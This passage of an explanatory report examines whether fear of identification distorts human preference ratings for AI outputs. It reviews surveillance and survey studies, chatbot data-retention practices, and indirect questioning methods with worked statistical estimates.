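Researchers surveyed members of a panel and told some of them that the team would share de-identified answers with other researchers. On average, people who read this notice scored differently on an index of attitudes to abortion than people who did not. Answers to other questions also differed, but not all in the same direction. When the researchers repeated the experiment online, they found no significant effect on attitudes to abortion or on racial attitudes.

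The first result is striking because the notice was so mild. It promised that the shared answers would not identify anyone, and academic researchers have little power to punish a stranger for her views on abortion. If the effect was real, people may have reacted only to the thought of a larger audience, which would be closer to embarrassment than to fear.

There are good reasons to doubt that the abortion result was real. An experiment that compares many questions will probably find a sizeable difference on one of them by chance. The online replication tested the abortion result more directly and found no difference. The lack of a common direction is harder to interpret. Chance would produce it, but it could also occur if people had different ideas about which answers the new readers would like.

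The replication leaves open the possibility that notices sometimes matter. People on online panels may already assume that many researchers will see their answers, in which case they learned nothing new from the notice. The contractor's situation is also far more threatening, since she learns from a notice about storage that a company with power over her income can see her choices. The experiments measured survey answers, so they provide no direct evidence about preference labels.

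To reduce this uncertainty, an AI company that tests a notice should choose its main comparison in advance, such as the effect on sensitive pairs minus the effect on neutral pairs. It should also repeat the experiment with new raters before acting on a surprising result, because a difference like the one on the abortion index can disappear when the experiment is repeated.

### Surveillance and self-censorship

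People can also learn about logging from the news. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the agency's monitoring of the internet. Millions of people suddenly had reason to think that a government could see what they read and searched for. Researchers have used these disclosures to study self-censorship, mostly by comparing behaviour before and after them.

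In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism. Views dropped immediately after the revelations about NSA surveillance, and the trend changed from rising to falling. People may have avoided the articles because they feared that somebody would notice. But readers were not randomly assigned to hear about the surveillance, and public interest in terrorism changes for many other reasons. Penney tried to account for this by comparing the articles with others that should have worried readers less.

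Marthews and Tucker used a similar comparison in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, a working paper revised in 2017. They collected data on Google searches in the United States and 40 other countries, and had people rate how sensitive each search term was. After June 2013, searches fell most for terms that people rated as likely both to embarrass the searcher and to get them in trouble with the government.

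This resembles the comparison of sensitive and neutral pairs. The larger fall in searches for sensitive terms suggests that surveillance was a cause, provided that both kinds of search would otherwise have followed the same trend. The result also suggests that fear and embarrassment can reinforce each other, which is another reason researchers find them hard to separate.

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff randomly assigned some of her 255 participants to read a reminder that the NSA could monitor their online activity. She then showed participants an invented Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or like it. Perceived surveillance was associated with more silence mainly among people who believed that others disagreed with them and who thought such surveillance was justified.

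Stoycheff randomly assigned the reminder, but she couldn't assign people's views about surveillance or their impressions of what others thought. People who consider surveillance justified may differ in other ways, so the experiment can't show that this belief caused the silence. Participants also only reported how they would respond to a hypothetical post.

The studies of Wikipedia and Google recorded what people did when the threat was real, but other events could have caused the changes. Stoycheff controlled who saw the reminder, though in an artificial situation. None of these studies measured how people rate AI outputs.

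An AI company could combine the strengths of both when it next changes its storage rules. It could introduce the change to a randomly chosen half of its users a few weeks early and compare their ratings with those of users still under the old rules. Companies normally announce such a change to everyone at once, which allows only a before-and-after comparison. With a staggered change, the stakes would be real, and news stories during those weeks would affect both groups. Some users under the old rules would hear about the new ones from friends or the press, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

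### How much people tell chatbots

If logging frightened chatbot users, they would presumably hold back in conversation, and the experiment by Cox and colleagues gives limited support for this. Participants chatted twice, about a day apart, once about loneliness and relationships and once about hobbies. When discussing loneliness, people who had the forgetful chatbot reported feeling more comfortable disclosing things than people whose chatbot remembered, averaging 5.98 versus 5.53 on a 7-point scale. There was no clear difference for hobbies.

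The difference appeared only when the first conversation was about loneliness. People who had already chatted about books and music felt about equally comfortable with either chatbot the next day. Testing only one conversation could therefore give the wrong impression of how regular users behave.

Feeling comfortable is also different from being honest. Participants rated their own honesty at 6.58 with the forgetful chatbot and 6.45 with the other chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. Both averages are so close to the top of the scale that a real improvement would be hard to detect. Participants also wrote more to the forgetful chatbot, about 84 words compared with 71, but this difference was not statistically significant.

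The chatbots also differed in ways other than memory. One called itself a stranger who would stay free of judgement. The other called itself a companion, talked about getting to know the user, and displayed the previous day's conversation on the screen. People may have disliked the pushy friendliness more than the storage. Being told that the chatbot would not save the conversation also led some people to expect questions about secrets, and one participant seemed puzzled that it asked none.

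Surveys suggest that people worry about their chats being stored but share sensitive information anyway. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% described chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their chats would stay private. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, 35% had discussed their finances, and 13% had asked for legal guidance.

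Tran and colleagues also ran an experiment within the survey. Each person read 30 short descriptions of imaginary situations in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the conversations and whether the user had consented. The average rating was low, about 38. Ratings were 4 points lower when nobody had informed the user than when someone had asked for consent in advance, and leaving in personally identifying information lowered ratings by 2 points. Informing users without asking for their consent made no detectable difference, which is mildly encouraging for experiments that rely on plain notices.

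The ratings did not detectably differ by who received the data, even between a hospital and a government agency. A theory based on fear of punishment would predict a difference, since a government can do more harm to its critics than a hospital can. But the participants were ordinary users imagining a general use of their data, and few probably had a particular reason to fear the government. Thirty descriptions with seven changing details are also a lot to read closely. The experiment measured opinions about data sharing, so it can't show whether people would change what they write or how they rate an answer.

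*Disclose with Care* measured behaviour more directly. Its participants discussed their use of AI in job interviews, which some applicants hide from employers. One group could edit its transcript freely afterwards, another could edit it with suggestions from an AI system that highlighted identifying details, and a third could not edit at all. The final transcripts contained this many identifying details per message:

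| Condition | Identifying details per message |
|---|---|
| No editing | 0.247 |
| Free editing | 0.259 |
| Editing with AI suggestions | 0.107 |

People who regretted revealing too much could have used free editing to remove it, but few did. Only 19% of edits in that group reduced identifying information, while 69% left it unchanged and 12% increased it. With AI suggestions, people removed about 41% of the identifying details in their transcripts.

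The results suggest that participants left in their employers' names and other details more from lack of awareness than from lack of fear. Many removed these details once something drew attention to them. A detailed notice about storage could similarly make raters cautious if they had never thought about storage before. The experiment would then detect caution that was absent from the company's earlier data.

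People also reveal a lot when no researcher is involved. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed about 138,000 conversations that 300 users donated from their ChatGPT histories. Health was the most common topic, followed by finance. By mid-2025, most of these users were disclosing personal data, and the kinds of data had become more varied.

Most of the donors had no reason to expect that a researcher would ever read their conversations, so the study could not have influenced much of what they wrote. But users of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, know in advance that the service will share what they write. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 frequent WildChat users and found that the donors' conversations averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 for the WildChat users. Knowing about the sharing may have made WildChat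 users more careful, but they also chose a different service, and the two groups probably used chatbots for different purposes. The donor sample was also biased, because anyone with a very embarrassing history could decline to donate it.

These studies contain more evidence of people telling chatbots too much than of fear making them tell too little, but they don't show that ratings are free of fear. People who ask about a worrying symptom get an answer in return for disclosing it, while rating that answer usually gets them nothing, so even a slight fear could stop them from rating. Rating may also be riskier when a conversation contains more personal details, because clicking the button sends all of it to the company.

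### What providers keep

The rating buttons on the main chatbots are logged channels. A single rating can lead OpenAI or Anthropic to keep and use the whole conversation. The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected show that ratings also stay connected to the account, because the data users requested from OpenAI included a list of the responses they had rated.

Temporary chats are logged too. In help pages from 2025, OpenAI promised to leave temporary chats out of the user's history and training, but it could keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Anthropic had similar rules for Claude's incognito chats. Google said it would keep Gemini's temporary chats for up to 72 hours, partly to process any feedback the user gave. Companies revise these rules often, so researchers should check the current page on the day an experiment starts and quote it exactly.

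Opting out of training limits how a company uses a conversation, but the company can still store it. ChatGPT users who opt out still see their old chats in their history, and OpenAI generally takes up to 30 days to erase a chat after they delete it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training. For users who refuse, it has a 30-day retention period for deleted chats.

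Hadi Nezhad and colleagues cite research in which many ChatGPT users didn't know they could opt out of training or didn't understand what the option did. An experimenter therefore has to ask participants whether they believe their chats are traceable, and can't infer this from whether they use a temporary or an ordinary chat.

Existing ratings from temporary and ordinary chats are hard to compare because people choose which kind of chat to open. Someone with a dispute at work may switch to a temporary chat because of it, so the two sets of ratings will concern different subjects and come from different people. Randomly assigning people to temporary chats would solve this, but a temporary chat usually ignores what the chatbot remembers about the user, so its answers may be less helpful and get lower ratings for that reason alone. Showing both groups the same ready-made pairs avoids both problems.

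### When a court overrides deletion

A company may be legally required to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the conversations as possible evidence. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, but not those of Enterprise customers.

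OpenAI opposed the order, and its duty to preserve new conversations ended in September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside. The court later required it to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. A user who opened a temporary chat that spring, believing it would be deleted within 30 days, had relied on a promise that OpenAI made honestly but could not keep.

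Researchers who promise to delete records may be unable to keep that promise. Suppose they tell a contractor that they will delete the link between her name and her votes after a week. If a court orders the company on the third day to preserve its records, they cannot delete it. They should instead write that they will delete the link after a week unless the law requires them to keep it. This statement is accurate, but a frightened person may notice the exception most.

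It is safer never to attach raters' names to their votes, because a court can order a company to preserve such a record but cannot recover one that was never made. Group totals and noise added on the rater's device offer the same kind of protection, as long as no other system has kept the original votes.

This also helps against leaks. Tran and colleagues report that the chatbot provider WotNot left more than 340,000 private chat logs exposed in 2024, and that ChatGPT conversations containing passport numbers and medical records appeared in Google's search results in 2025. The users had shared those conversations without realising that strangers could find them.

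Researchers sometimes have to delay deletion, for instance to link two sessions by the same rater. They should then decide in advance what to do if a preservation order arrives. They would have to stop enrolling people under the old notice and tell earlier participants what had happened. Votes cast before the order could stay in the analysis, since those raters answered under the original promise of deletion. Votes cast after the news became public need a separate analysis, because raters who had heard about the order would have had good reason to doubt that their answers would be deleted.

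## Estimating hidden answers when no channel is trusted

Some contractors won't believe any promise about anonymity or how their answers are stored. If the company has punished critics before, they may assume that an unsigned form carries a hidden code that identifies them, and the researchers may have no way to convince them otherwise.

When raters don't believe they are anonymous, the experiment understates the effect of fear, because the anonymous group is afraid too. Suppose 54% of raters truly prefer the critical answer about the company, but only 40% of the named group and 43% of a distrustful anonymous group choose it. The measured effect is then 3 percentage points instead of 14.

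A manipulation check can reveal some of this disbelief, and analysts can adjust the result upward to account for it, but frightened raters may also hide their disbelief. Researchers can instead add a third group that answers by indirect questioning. These methods mix each rater's answer with chance, or with her answers to harmless questions, so her protection depends mainly on arithmetic she can check and much less on the company keeping its word. If the third group's estimate is 54% and the anonymous group's is 43%, the anonymous estimate is probably 11 percentage points too low.

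### Hidden answers in an anonymous survey

People hold back even in surveys that look very safe. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, surveyed 2,516 people on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants used their own computers and never gave identifying information. About half answered eight questions about sexuality directly. The others saw each sensitive statement in a list with four unrelated ones and reported only how many of the five were true for them. Six of the results were as follows, with 95% margins of error for the differences:

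| Answer | Asked directly | Estimated from lists | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not heterosexual | 11.3% | 18.6% | +7.3 (± 7.0) |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17.2% | 27.4% | +10.1 (± 7.5) |
| Not happy to have a lesbian, gay or bisexual manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | +10.8 (± 7.4) |
| Hiring discrimination should not be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | +10.3 (± 6.5) |
| Opposes legal same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% | +4.2 (± 6.2) |
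| Gay people can choose to change their orientation | 22.2% | 15.2% | −7.0 (± 6.9) |

In the same anonymous survey, some people apparently hid that they weren't heterosexual, and others hid their discomfort with a gay manager. The researchers also tested the lists with eight harmless statements. For seven of them, the list results didn't differ significantly from answers to direct questions, so counting from a list doesn't seem to inflate answers by itself.

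Coffman and colleagues attribute the hidden answers mainly to social norms, and the survey can't separate embarrassment from fear. Mechanical Turk also pays its workers through accounts, so some participants may have doubted that they were anonymous. Many paid annotators would have the same reason for doubt. The sample was young and unusually liberal, so the percentages don't describe the US population. The data are also survey answers, though the question about a manager does at least ask for an opinion about someone with power at work.

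### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the original method of indirect questioning in 1965. Suppose the contractor has read the critical and polite answers and has a spinner that only she can see. With probability p, it points to the statement "The critical answer is better." Otherwise, it points to "The polite answer is better." She reports only whether the statement is true, so a "yes" could come from someone with either opinion.

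Let π be the share of raters who prefer the critical answer, and λ the share who say "yes". Some of the yes answers come from raters who prefer the critical answer and got the statement about it, a share of pπ. The rest come from raters who prefer the polite answer and got the other statement, a share of (1 − p)(1 − π). Adding them gives:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + 1 − p

Rearranging this gives Warner's estimator:

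π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If the spinner points to the critical statement three quarters of the time and 52% of raters say "yes", the estimated share of raters who agree with the critical statement is (0.52 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.54. The spinner must not point to the two statements equally often, because then half of the raters would say "yes" whatever they thought, and the formula would divide by zero.

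The randomness makes the estimate less precise. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues give its variance for n respondents as:

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / [n(2p − 1)²]

The left-hand part is the variance of a direct question, and the spinner adds the rest. In this example the two parts are about 0.25/n and 0.75/n, so the spinner makes the variance about four times as large. With 1,000 raters, the margin of error is 6.2 points, compared with 3.1 for a direct question. Matching the direct question would take about 4,000 raters.

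The contractor's protection is also incomplete. A manager who sees her "yes", and knows the overall figures, can calculate a 78% chance that she prefers the critical answer (0.75 × 0.54 / 0.52). A spinner closer to even odds would protect her better, but at a steep cost:

| Chance of getting the critical statement | Chance that someone who says "yes" prefers the critical answer | Variance compared with a direct question |
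|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 25 times |
| 75% | 78% | 4 times |
| 90% | 91% | 1.6 times |

### List experiments and the crosswise model

Coffman and colleagues use a list experiment. Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections. Interviewers read one group a list of four things that might have happened to them during the campaign, such as meeting a politician, and asked how many had happened. Another group heard the same list with a fifth item about voting for a party or politician because of a gift of money.

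According to the published counts, the groups' average answers were 1.73 and 1.96. The difference suggests that money influenced the votes of about 23% of people, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Asking directly produced a clearly lower figure. But when the fifth item asked only about receiving money, the list and the direct question gave similar results. Respondents were apparently willing to say they had taken the money but not that it had influenced their votes.

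This calculation assumes that the extra item doesn't change how people count the other four, and that people count it honestly. Honesty is hardest for someone to whom all five items apply, because answering "five" reveals that the extra item applies to her, so she may say "four". Coffman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing harmless statements that seldom apply to the same person, such as having played a lot of video games as a child and remembering the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986. Fewer than 7% of their participants gave the lowest or highest possible answer for any question.

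List experiments need very large samples because only half of the respondents see the sensitive item and the other items add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that the variance is typically about 14 times that of a direct question, so a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers. A somewhat biased direct question can therefore give an estimate closer to the truth than an unbiased list experiment. According to the *Errata* to their article, a list experiment with 1,000 people is the better choice only if fear or embarrassment shifts direct answers by more than 5.6 percentage points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points.

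Proving that people are hiding something is harder still. With 1,000 respondents, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the bias only if it exceeds 16 points. Giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive item in only one, roughly halves the variance.

The crosswise model replaces the spinner with a fact about the respondent. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* gives the example of pairing "I have used cocaine" with "I was born in November or December". Respondents say either that exactly one statement is true or that both or neither are. Researchers know roughly what share of people were born in those months, so they can calculate the share who have used cocaine. The formula is the same as Warner's, with the chance of a November or December birthday in place of p.

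An employer usually knows its contractors' birthdays and could use them to decode the answers, so a company would have to use something it can't look up, such as the birthday of a friend the contractor doesn't name. *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2021) reports that existing studies have used the birthdays of relatives and acquaintances as well as respondents' own.

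### Fear of governments and employers

Embarrassment could explain most of Coffman and colleagues' results, but fear of punishment is a more likely reason for people to hide their opinions of an authoritarian government. Blair and colleagues cite polls in which 89% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin and 93% of Chinese respondents supported their central government. Citizens of such countries know which answer the regime wants, may suspect that informants can find out what they said, and could face harassment or prison for the wrong answer.

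The average 14.2-point overstatement of support mentioned earlier comes from 21 list experiments in authoritarian settings and has a 95% interval of about 7 to 21 points. In 13 experiments on answers people might hide, such as criticism of a regime, direct questions understated the true figure by about 8 points, with an interval of 0 to 16. Results varied widely between studies. Under Blair and colleagues' model, the overstatement of support would fall between 4.5 and 23.9 points in half of such settings, and in some there might be none.

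An average across many countries may not hold for any one of them. But even if 14 points of the Russian figure were due to fear, about 75% of respondents would still support Putin, so fear can greatly inflate a majority that would exist without it. The error could also be larger than these experiments suggest, because people who fear the state may not trust a list either.

Blair and colleagues also found that people understated vote buying by 8.4 points across 19 studies, with an interval from 3.7 to 13.3. Selling a vote is illegal in most places, and Blair and colleagues cite research suggesting that Russian voters may worry about their employers, who have special ways to retaliate. But people may also be ashamed of seeming poor enough to need the money.

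In the experiment closest to the contractor's situation, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) asked workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh by telephone whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*). They randomly divided 2,245 workers into nine groups that received different combinations of methods (J-PAL, *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*).

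Some workers answered directly. For others, the researchers used "hard garbling", in which the survey automatically records a fixed share of "no" answers as "yes". If a supervisor ever saw a complaint, the worker could truthfully point out that the survey might have invented it. If the survey changes a share g of the "no" answers, and λ is the share of recorded complaints, the share of workers who really complained is (λ − g) / (1 − g). Boudreau and colleagues found large increases in reporting:

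| Type of harassment | Asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | about 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | about 6.7% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 45% | about 14.4% |

The larger percentages are rough estimates. If half of the workers had answered directly, 1.5% would be only about 17 people, and a few more complaints from that half would have changed the 290% considerably. Nobody could check whether the reports were true. Workers may have stayed silent out of shame as well as fear, and garbling protects against both.

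The experiment also tested a measure closer to ordinary anonymity, which was to leave the worker's team number out of her answers. This did not significantly increase reporting, and neither did a longer, friendlier conversation at the start. Workers may have doubted that leaving out the number would protect them, or they may not have cared about it, since the researchers had called them on their own phones.

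### When people don't follow the instructions

Garbling happens automatically, but a respondent using a coin or a spinner has to follow instructions that may seem strange. *Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2010) tested whether people follow such instructions by asking Americans if they had voted. Surveys usually overstate turnout, so a method that made people more honest should have lowered the estimate.

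In one online survey, respondents flipped a coin. Those who got tails had to click "no", and those who got heads had to say truthfully whether they had voted. Even if everyone had voted, at most about half should have clicked "yes". Estimated turnout was 102% (95% interval 97.6% to 106.4%), compared with 59.5% from direct questions. A telephone survey using a different version of the method gave 112%, compared with 72% from direct questions. In that survey, 15.8% of respondents failed to answer the coin question, compared with 0.6% for the direct question.

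Confusion doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the gap between the two methods was largest among the most educated respondents. Some people who had voted may have been unwilling to click "no" just because a coin flip required it. Raters could be similarly reluctant. A contractor who likes the polite answer may refuse to give a reply that makes her look critical.

Even a few raters who ignore the instructions can distort the estimate, because the formula that removes the noise also magnifies errors. Suppose a tenth of raters in the spinner example ignore the spinner and always say "no", the safer reply. The share of yes answers falls from 52% to 46.8%, and the estimate falls from 54% to about 44%. The researchers would miss about 10 points of genuine criticism and have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

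Random answers cause a different problem. Someone who picks between the crosswise model's two replies at random counts, on average, as a person with a 50% chance of having used cocaine. If nobody in a survey had ever used it and a tenth of respondents answered at random, the estimate would be 5%. Most studies have no way to tell these false positives from real admissions.

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, avoided this problem by having 6,505 people play online dice games in which the researchers could find out who had cheated. They then asked the players about cheating in several ways. Two versions of randomised response produced no less misreporting than direct questions. The crosswise model got more cheaters to confess, but it also made more of the honest players appear to confess. Researchers without records of who had cheated would have counted both increases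 as success.

### The case for indirect methods

The evidence for these methods is weaker than the large number of studies suggests. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled six studies in which researchers knew that every respondent had the sensitive trait. Randomised response missed 38% of them, compared with 42% for face-to-face interviews, 47% for paper questionnaires and 62% for computer questionnaires. These averages are imprecise, and in two of the six studies face-to-face interviews did better than randomised response. Because every respondent had the trait, the studies could not have detected false confessions.

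Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also pooled 32 studies in which the true answers were unknown. Randomised response gave the higher figure, or the lower one where people tend to boast, for 168 of 226 questions. Its advantage grew with the sensitivity of the topic. Greater honesty should produce this pattern, but Holbrook and Krosnick reply that randomised response may increase reports of everything, including things people are proud of. Their own results for voting support this.

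The evidence for the crosswise model is similar. Sagoe and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and found that the model tends to produce higher estimates than direct questions, especially for sensitive behaviour. Only one of those studies compared individual answers with the truth. The difference almost disappeared when about half of the people asked directly had already said "yes". This may be because something half the population admits to isn't very sensitive, but random ticking would produce the same pattern, since it pulls estimates towards 50% and barely changes those already there.

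Two experiments by defenders of the crosswise model address this problem more directly. In *Nothing but the truth?*, Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021) asked 1,946 students about a risky behaviour in traffic and told some of them to fake a good impression. The instruction badly distorted the direct answers but had no effect on the crosswise estimates. Students also thought the crosswise questions were more confidential. The result suggests that faking is difficult with this method, although the instruction wouldn't have affected people who ticked at random either. In *More than random responding*, Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) tried to separate honest confessions from random answers, and reported evidence that random answers can't explain the model's results.

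List experiments also do better than direct questions on average. *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler, 2019) pooled 303 comparisons from 89 papers and found an advantage of 8.5 points, if the less flattering figure is the true one. The advantage was larger in Africa, Asia and the Arab world. But the paper predicts that lists could do anywhere from 11 points worse to 28 points better in a new study, and concludes that the technique works but "is not reliable".

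Blair and colleagues found that the bias is typically below 10 points, so the error from an indirect method could easily be larger than the bias it is meant to correct. An AI company should probably use an indirect method only if it has good reason to think its raters are frightened and distrustful, and has a way to check for false positives.

### Adapting the methods to preference labels

All of this evidence comes from surveys, but each method could work with a pair of AI outputs. The figures below assume that 54% of raters prefer the critical answer. The variance for a list experiment is the typical figure given by Blair and colleagues.

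| Method | What the rater does | Variance compared with a direct choice | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | Flips two coins and sometimes clicks the answer she likes less | 4 times | Her own coins |
| Crosswise model | Answers about the pair and a friend's birthday together | 4 times | That nobody knows whose birthday she used |
| List experiment | Counts how many of five statements are true | 14 times | That her total won't be zero or five |
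| Garbling | Clicks the answer she prefers | 3 times, if half of the polite choices change | The software that changes them |

**Randomised response** is easy to adapt because a preference label is a choice between two options. The contractor flips two coins. If both land heads, which happens a quarter of the time, she clicks the answer she likes less. Otherwise, she clicks the one she prefers. The company can even store her click under her name. She should use real coins, because the company's website could record how a virtual coin landed.

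To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between this group and an anonymous group, researchers would need about 1,000 raters in each. An ordinary comparison of named and anonymous raters would need about 400 in each. Each rater should judge only one sensitive pair, because every additional answer would make her real opinion easier to infer. Over ten pairs about the company, for example, a consistent critic would click the critical answer seven or eight times, and a consistent admirer two or three times.

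**The crosswise model** needs a similar number of people, but a rater never has to click an answer she thinks is worse. She could read "The critical answer is better" and "My friend was born in January, February or March", and say whether exactly one of them is true. She should choose the friend before seeing the question. This seems the most practical method for a third group that distrusts the company's software, if raters can practise on harmless examples first.

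**List experiments** suit a survey of several thousand chatbot users better than a team of 200 contractors, because detecting a 10-point bias would take roughly 2,600 people by Blair and colleagues' calculations. Everyone would read the same two outputs and count how many statements in a list they agree with, but only half would have a statement about the outputs in their list. Coffman and colleagues found that lists work better when the sensitive response is "no", so the statement should be "The polite answer is better", which critics would leave out of their count.

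**Garbling** is the easiest method for raters and the most practical for routine feedback. Raters click as usual, and the software records a fixed share of polite choices as critical, much like the noisy votes that a rater's own device could send. It protects common opinions less well than rare ones. If 6% of workers have a complaint and the software changes a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes", only about a quarter of recorded complaints are real. If 54% of raters prefer the critical answer, the same garbling rate leaves 85% of recorded critical choices genuine. Changing half of the polite choices would reduce this to 70%.

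Garbling also fails to hide polite choices, because every choice recorded as polite really was polite. That is fine if only critics have something to fear. If some raters fear colleagues who would resent praise for the company, randomised response or the crosswise model is safer.

The researchers should also use their chosen method on neutral pairs. If the indirect group likes the critical answer about the kettle maker much more than the anonymous group does, the method is probably distorting the results. In the pair about boiling an egg, nobody who is paying attention should prefer the train timetable, so a crosswise estimate of 10% would suggest that about a fifth of raters were clicking at random. With 1,000 raters, the crosswise estimate would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so the check would miss milder carelessness.

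## Calculating the fear effect from an experiment

Suppose the AI company randomly gives half of its contractors a named form and the other half an anonymous one, and everyone judges both sensitive and neutral pairs. The results below are invented, as are all the company's other figures.

| | Named group | Anonymous group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive pairs: chose the critical output | 42% | 54% | 12 points |
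| Neutral pairs: chose the reference output | 61% | 63% | 2 points |

The reference output is the answer in a neutral pair that matches the critical one, such as the critical answer about the kettle maker that closed decades ago.

### The difference in differences

Nobody has reason to fear the kettle maker, so something other than fear must explain the 2 points, if they aren't chance. Perhaps people are slightly gentler about everything under their own names. If the same thing also added 2 points on the sensitive pairs, 10 points remain:

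(54 − 42) − (63 − 61) = 10

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It assumes that, without fear, anonymity would have changed both kinds of choice by the same number of percentage points. That could easily be wrong if one kind had less room to change. For example, if 97% of the named group had already chosen the reference output, anonymity could have raised that share by at most 3 points.

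Some of the 10 points could also come from embarrassment in front of the company. Comparing the two forms can't separate embarrassment from fear, which is why the four-version design includes a binding commitment. The calculations below treat all 10 points as fear to keep the arithmetic simple.

Researchers sometimes skip the subtraction and report that anonymity had a significant effect on sensitive pairs but not on neutral ones. Suppose the effect was 5 points on sensitive pairs and 3 points on neutral ones, each with a margin of error of 4. Only the effect on sensitive pairs is statistically significant, but the difference is 2 points with a margin of nearly 6, so there is no good evidence that anonymity affected the two kinds of pairs differently. The statistics blog Data Colada describes this mistake as very common.

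### The effect in log-odds

Reward models usually work in log-odds, so it is useful to express the effect that way too. On the sensitive pairs, the difference between the groups is:

log(0.54/0.46) − log(0.42/0.58) = 0.16 − (−0.32) = 0.48

The same calculation for the neutral pairs gives 0.08, and subtracting this leaves 0.40. Under the Bradley–Terry model, fear has lowered the critical output's score by about 0.40 relative to the polite output's.

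This reading can fail because the larger difference in points may be the smaller one in log-odds. A change near 0% or 100% is larger in log-odds than the same change near 50%. Suppose anonymity raised the critical share from 50% to 60% and the reference share from 88% to 94%. The difference in differences would be +4 points, consistent with fear, but −0.35 in log-odds. Uri Simonsohn warned in a 2017 Data Colada post that the sign of an interaction in a log-odds regression need not match the sign of its effect on the probability. Researchers should choose one scale for the main test before they see the data, and use pairs whose shares are not too close to 0% or 100%.

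Pooling very different pairs also distorts the log-odds. Suppose anonymity adds exactly 1.0 to the log-odds of two sensitive pairs. In one, the critical share rises from 10% to 23%, and in the other from 77% to 90%. The average share rises from about 43% to 57%, a change of only 0.53 in log-odds. A company that wants to correct the scores of individual pairs therefore can't just use the log-odds of the overall percentages.

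### The share of supporters who hide their choice

A third way to express the result is as the share of people who prefer the critical output but hid their preference. Subtracting the 2 points from the anonymous group's 54% gives an adjusted figure of 52%. In the named group, 42% chose the critical output, so the hidden share is 10/52, or about 19%.

That figure is correct only if nobody hides the opposite opinion. Suppose 15 of every 100 raters hid their criticism from the company, and 5 hid their approval from colleagues in a dispute with it. The net change would still be 10 points, but the share of critics who hid their choice would be 15/52, or 29%.

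The calculation also depends on the adjusted anonymous figure being accurate. If the anonymous group was still frightened, and 60% of raters really prefer the critical output, the hidden share is 18/60, or 30%. An estimate from indirect questioning could reveal an error of that size. How researchers treat the 2 points matters much less. If the named form made people too gentle, 54% is closer to the truth than 52%, but the hidden share is still about 19% (10/54).

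### Correcting for disbelief

After the comparisons, the company asks everyone whether they think anyone could trace their choices. In the anonymous group, 80% think their choices are untraceable. So do 20% of the named group, perhaps because they assume that nobody will bother to look. The forms have therefore changed the beliefs of about 60% of raters. If the whole 10-point effect came from them, the effect among them is:

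10 / (0.80 − 0.20) = 16.7 points

*Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) shows when this kind of division is valid. Besides random assignment, it requires that the form affects choices only by changing what people believe about traceability. If anonymity also makes people careless, carelessness causes some of the 10 points, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies that error. Imbens and Angrist stress that randomisation doesn't guarantee this condition and that researchers can't test it directly.

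The division also requires that the forms never shift anyone's belief in the opposite direction to the one intended. Imbens and Angrist give the example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. Even if one is more lenient overall, she will probably reject some people the other would have accepted, which makes the method fail. The company's experiment would have the same problem if some contractors felt safe with their usual named form but saw a sudden promise of anonymity as a trap.

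A few such people can distort the estimate. Suppose the anonymous form reassures 65% of raters, who become 20 points more likely to choose the critical output, and alarms another 5%, who become 60 points less likely to choose it. The experiment would show an overall effect of 13 − 3 = 10 points and a belief gap of 65 − 5 = 60 points. The formula would then give 10 / 0.6 = 16.7 points, although the effect among the reassured raters was 20.

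Even when both conditions hold, the 16.7-point estimate applies only to the people whose belief changed. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes that extending such an estimate to everyone else requires further assumptions. The 20% who distrust the anonymous form may be the most frightened employees, or they may be cynics who say what they like anyway. If the same 16.7 points applied to them, full trust would raise the adjusted anonymous figure from 52% to about 55%, and the hidden share would rise from 19% to 24%.

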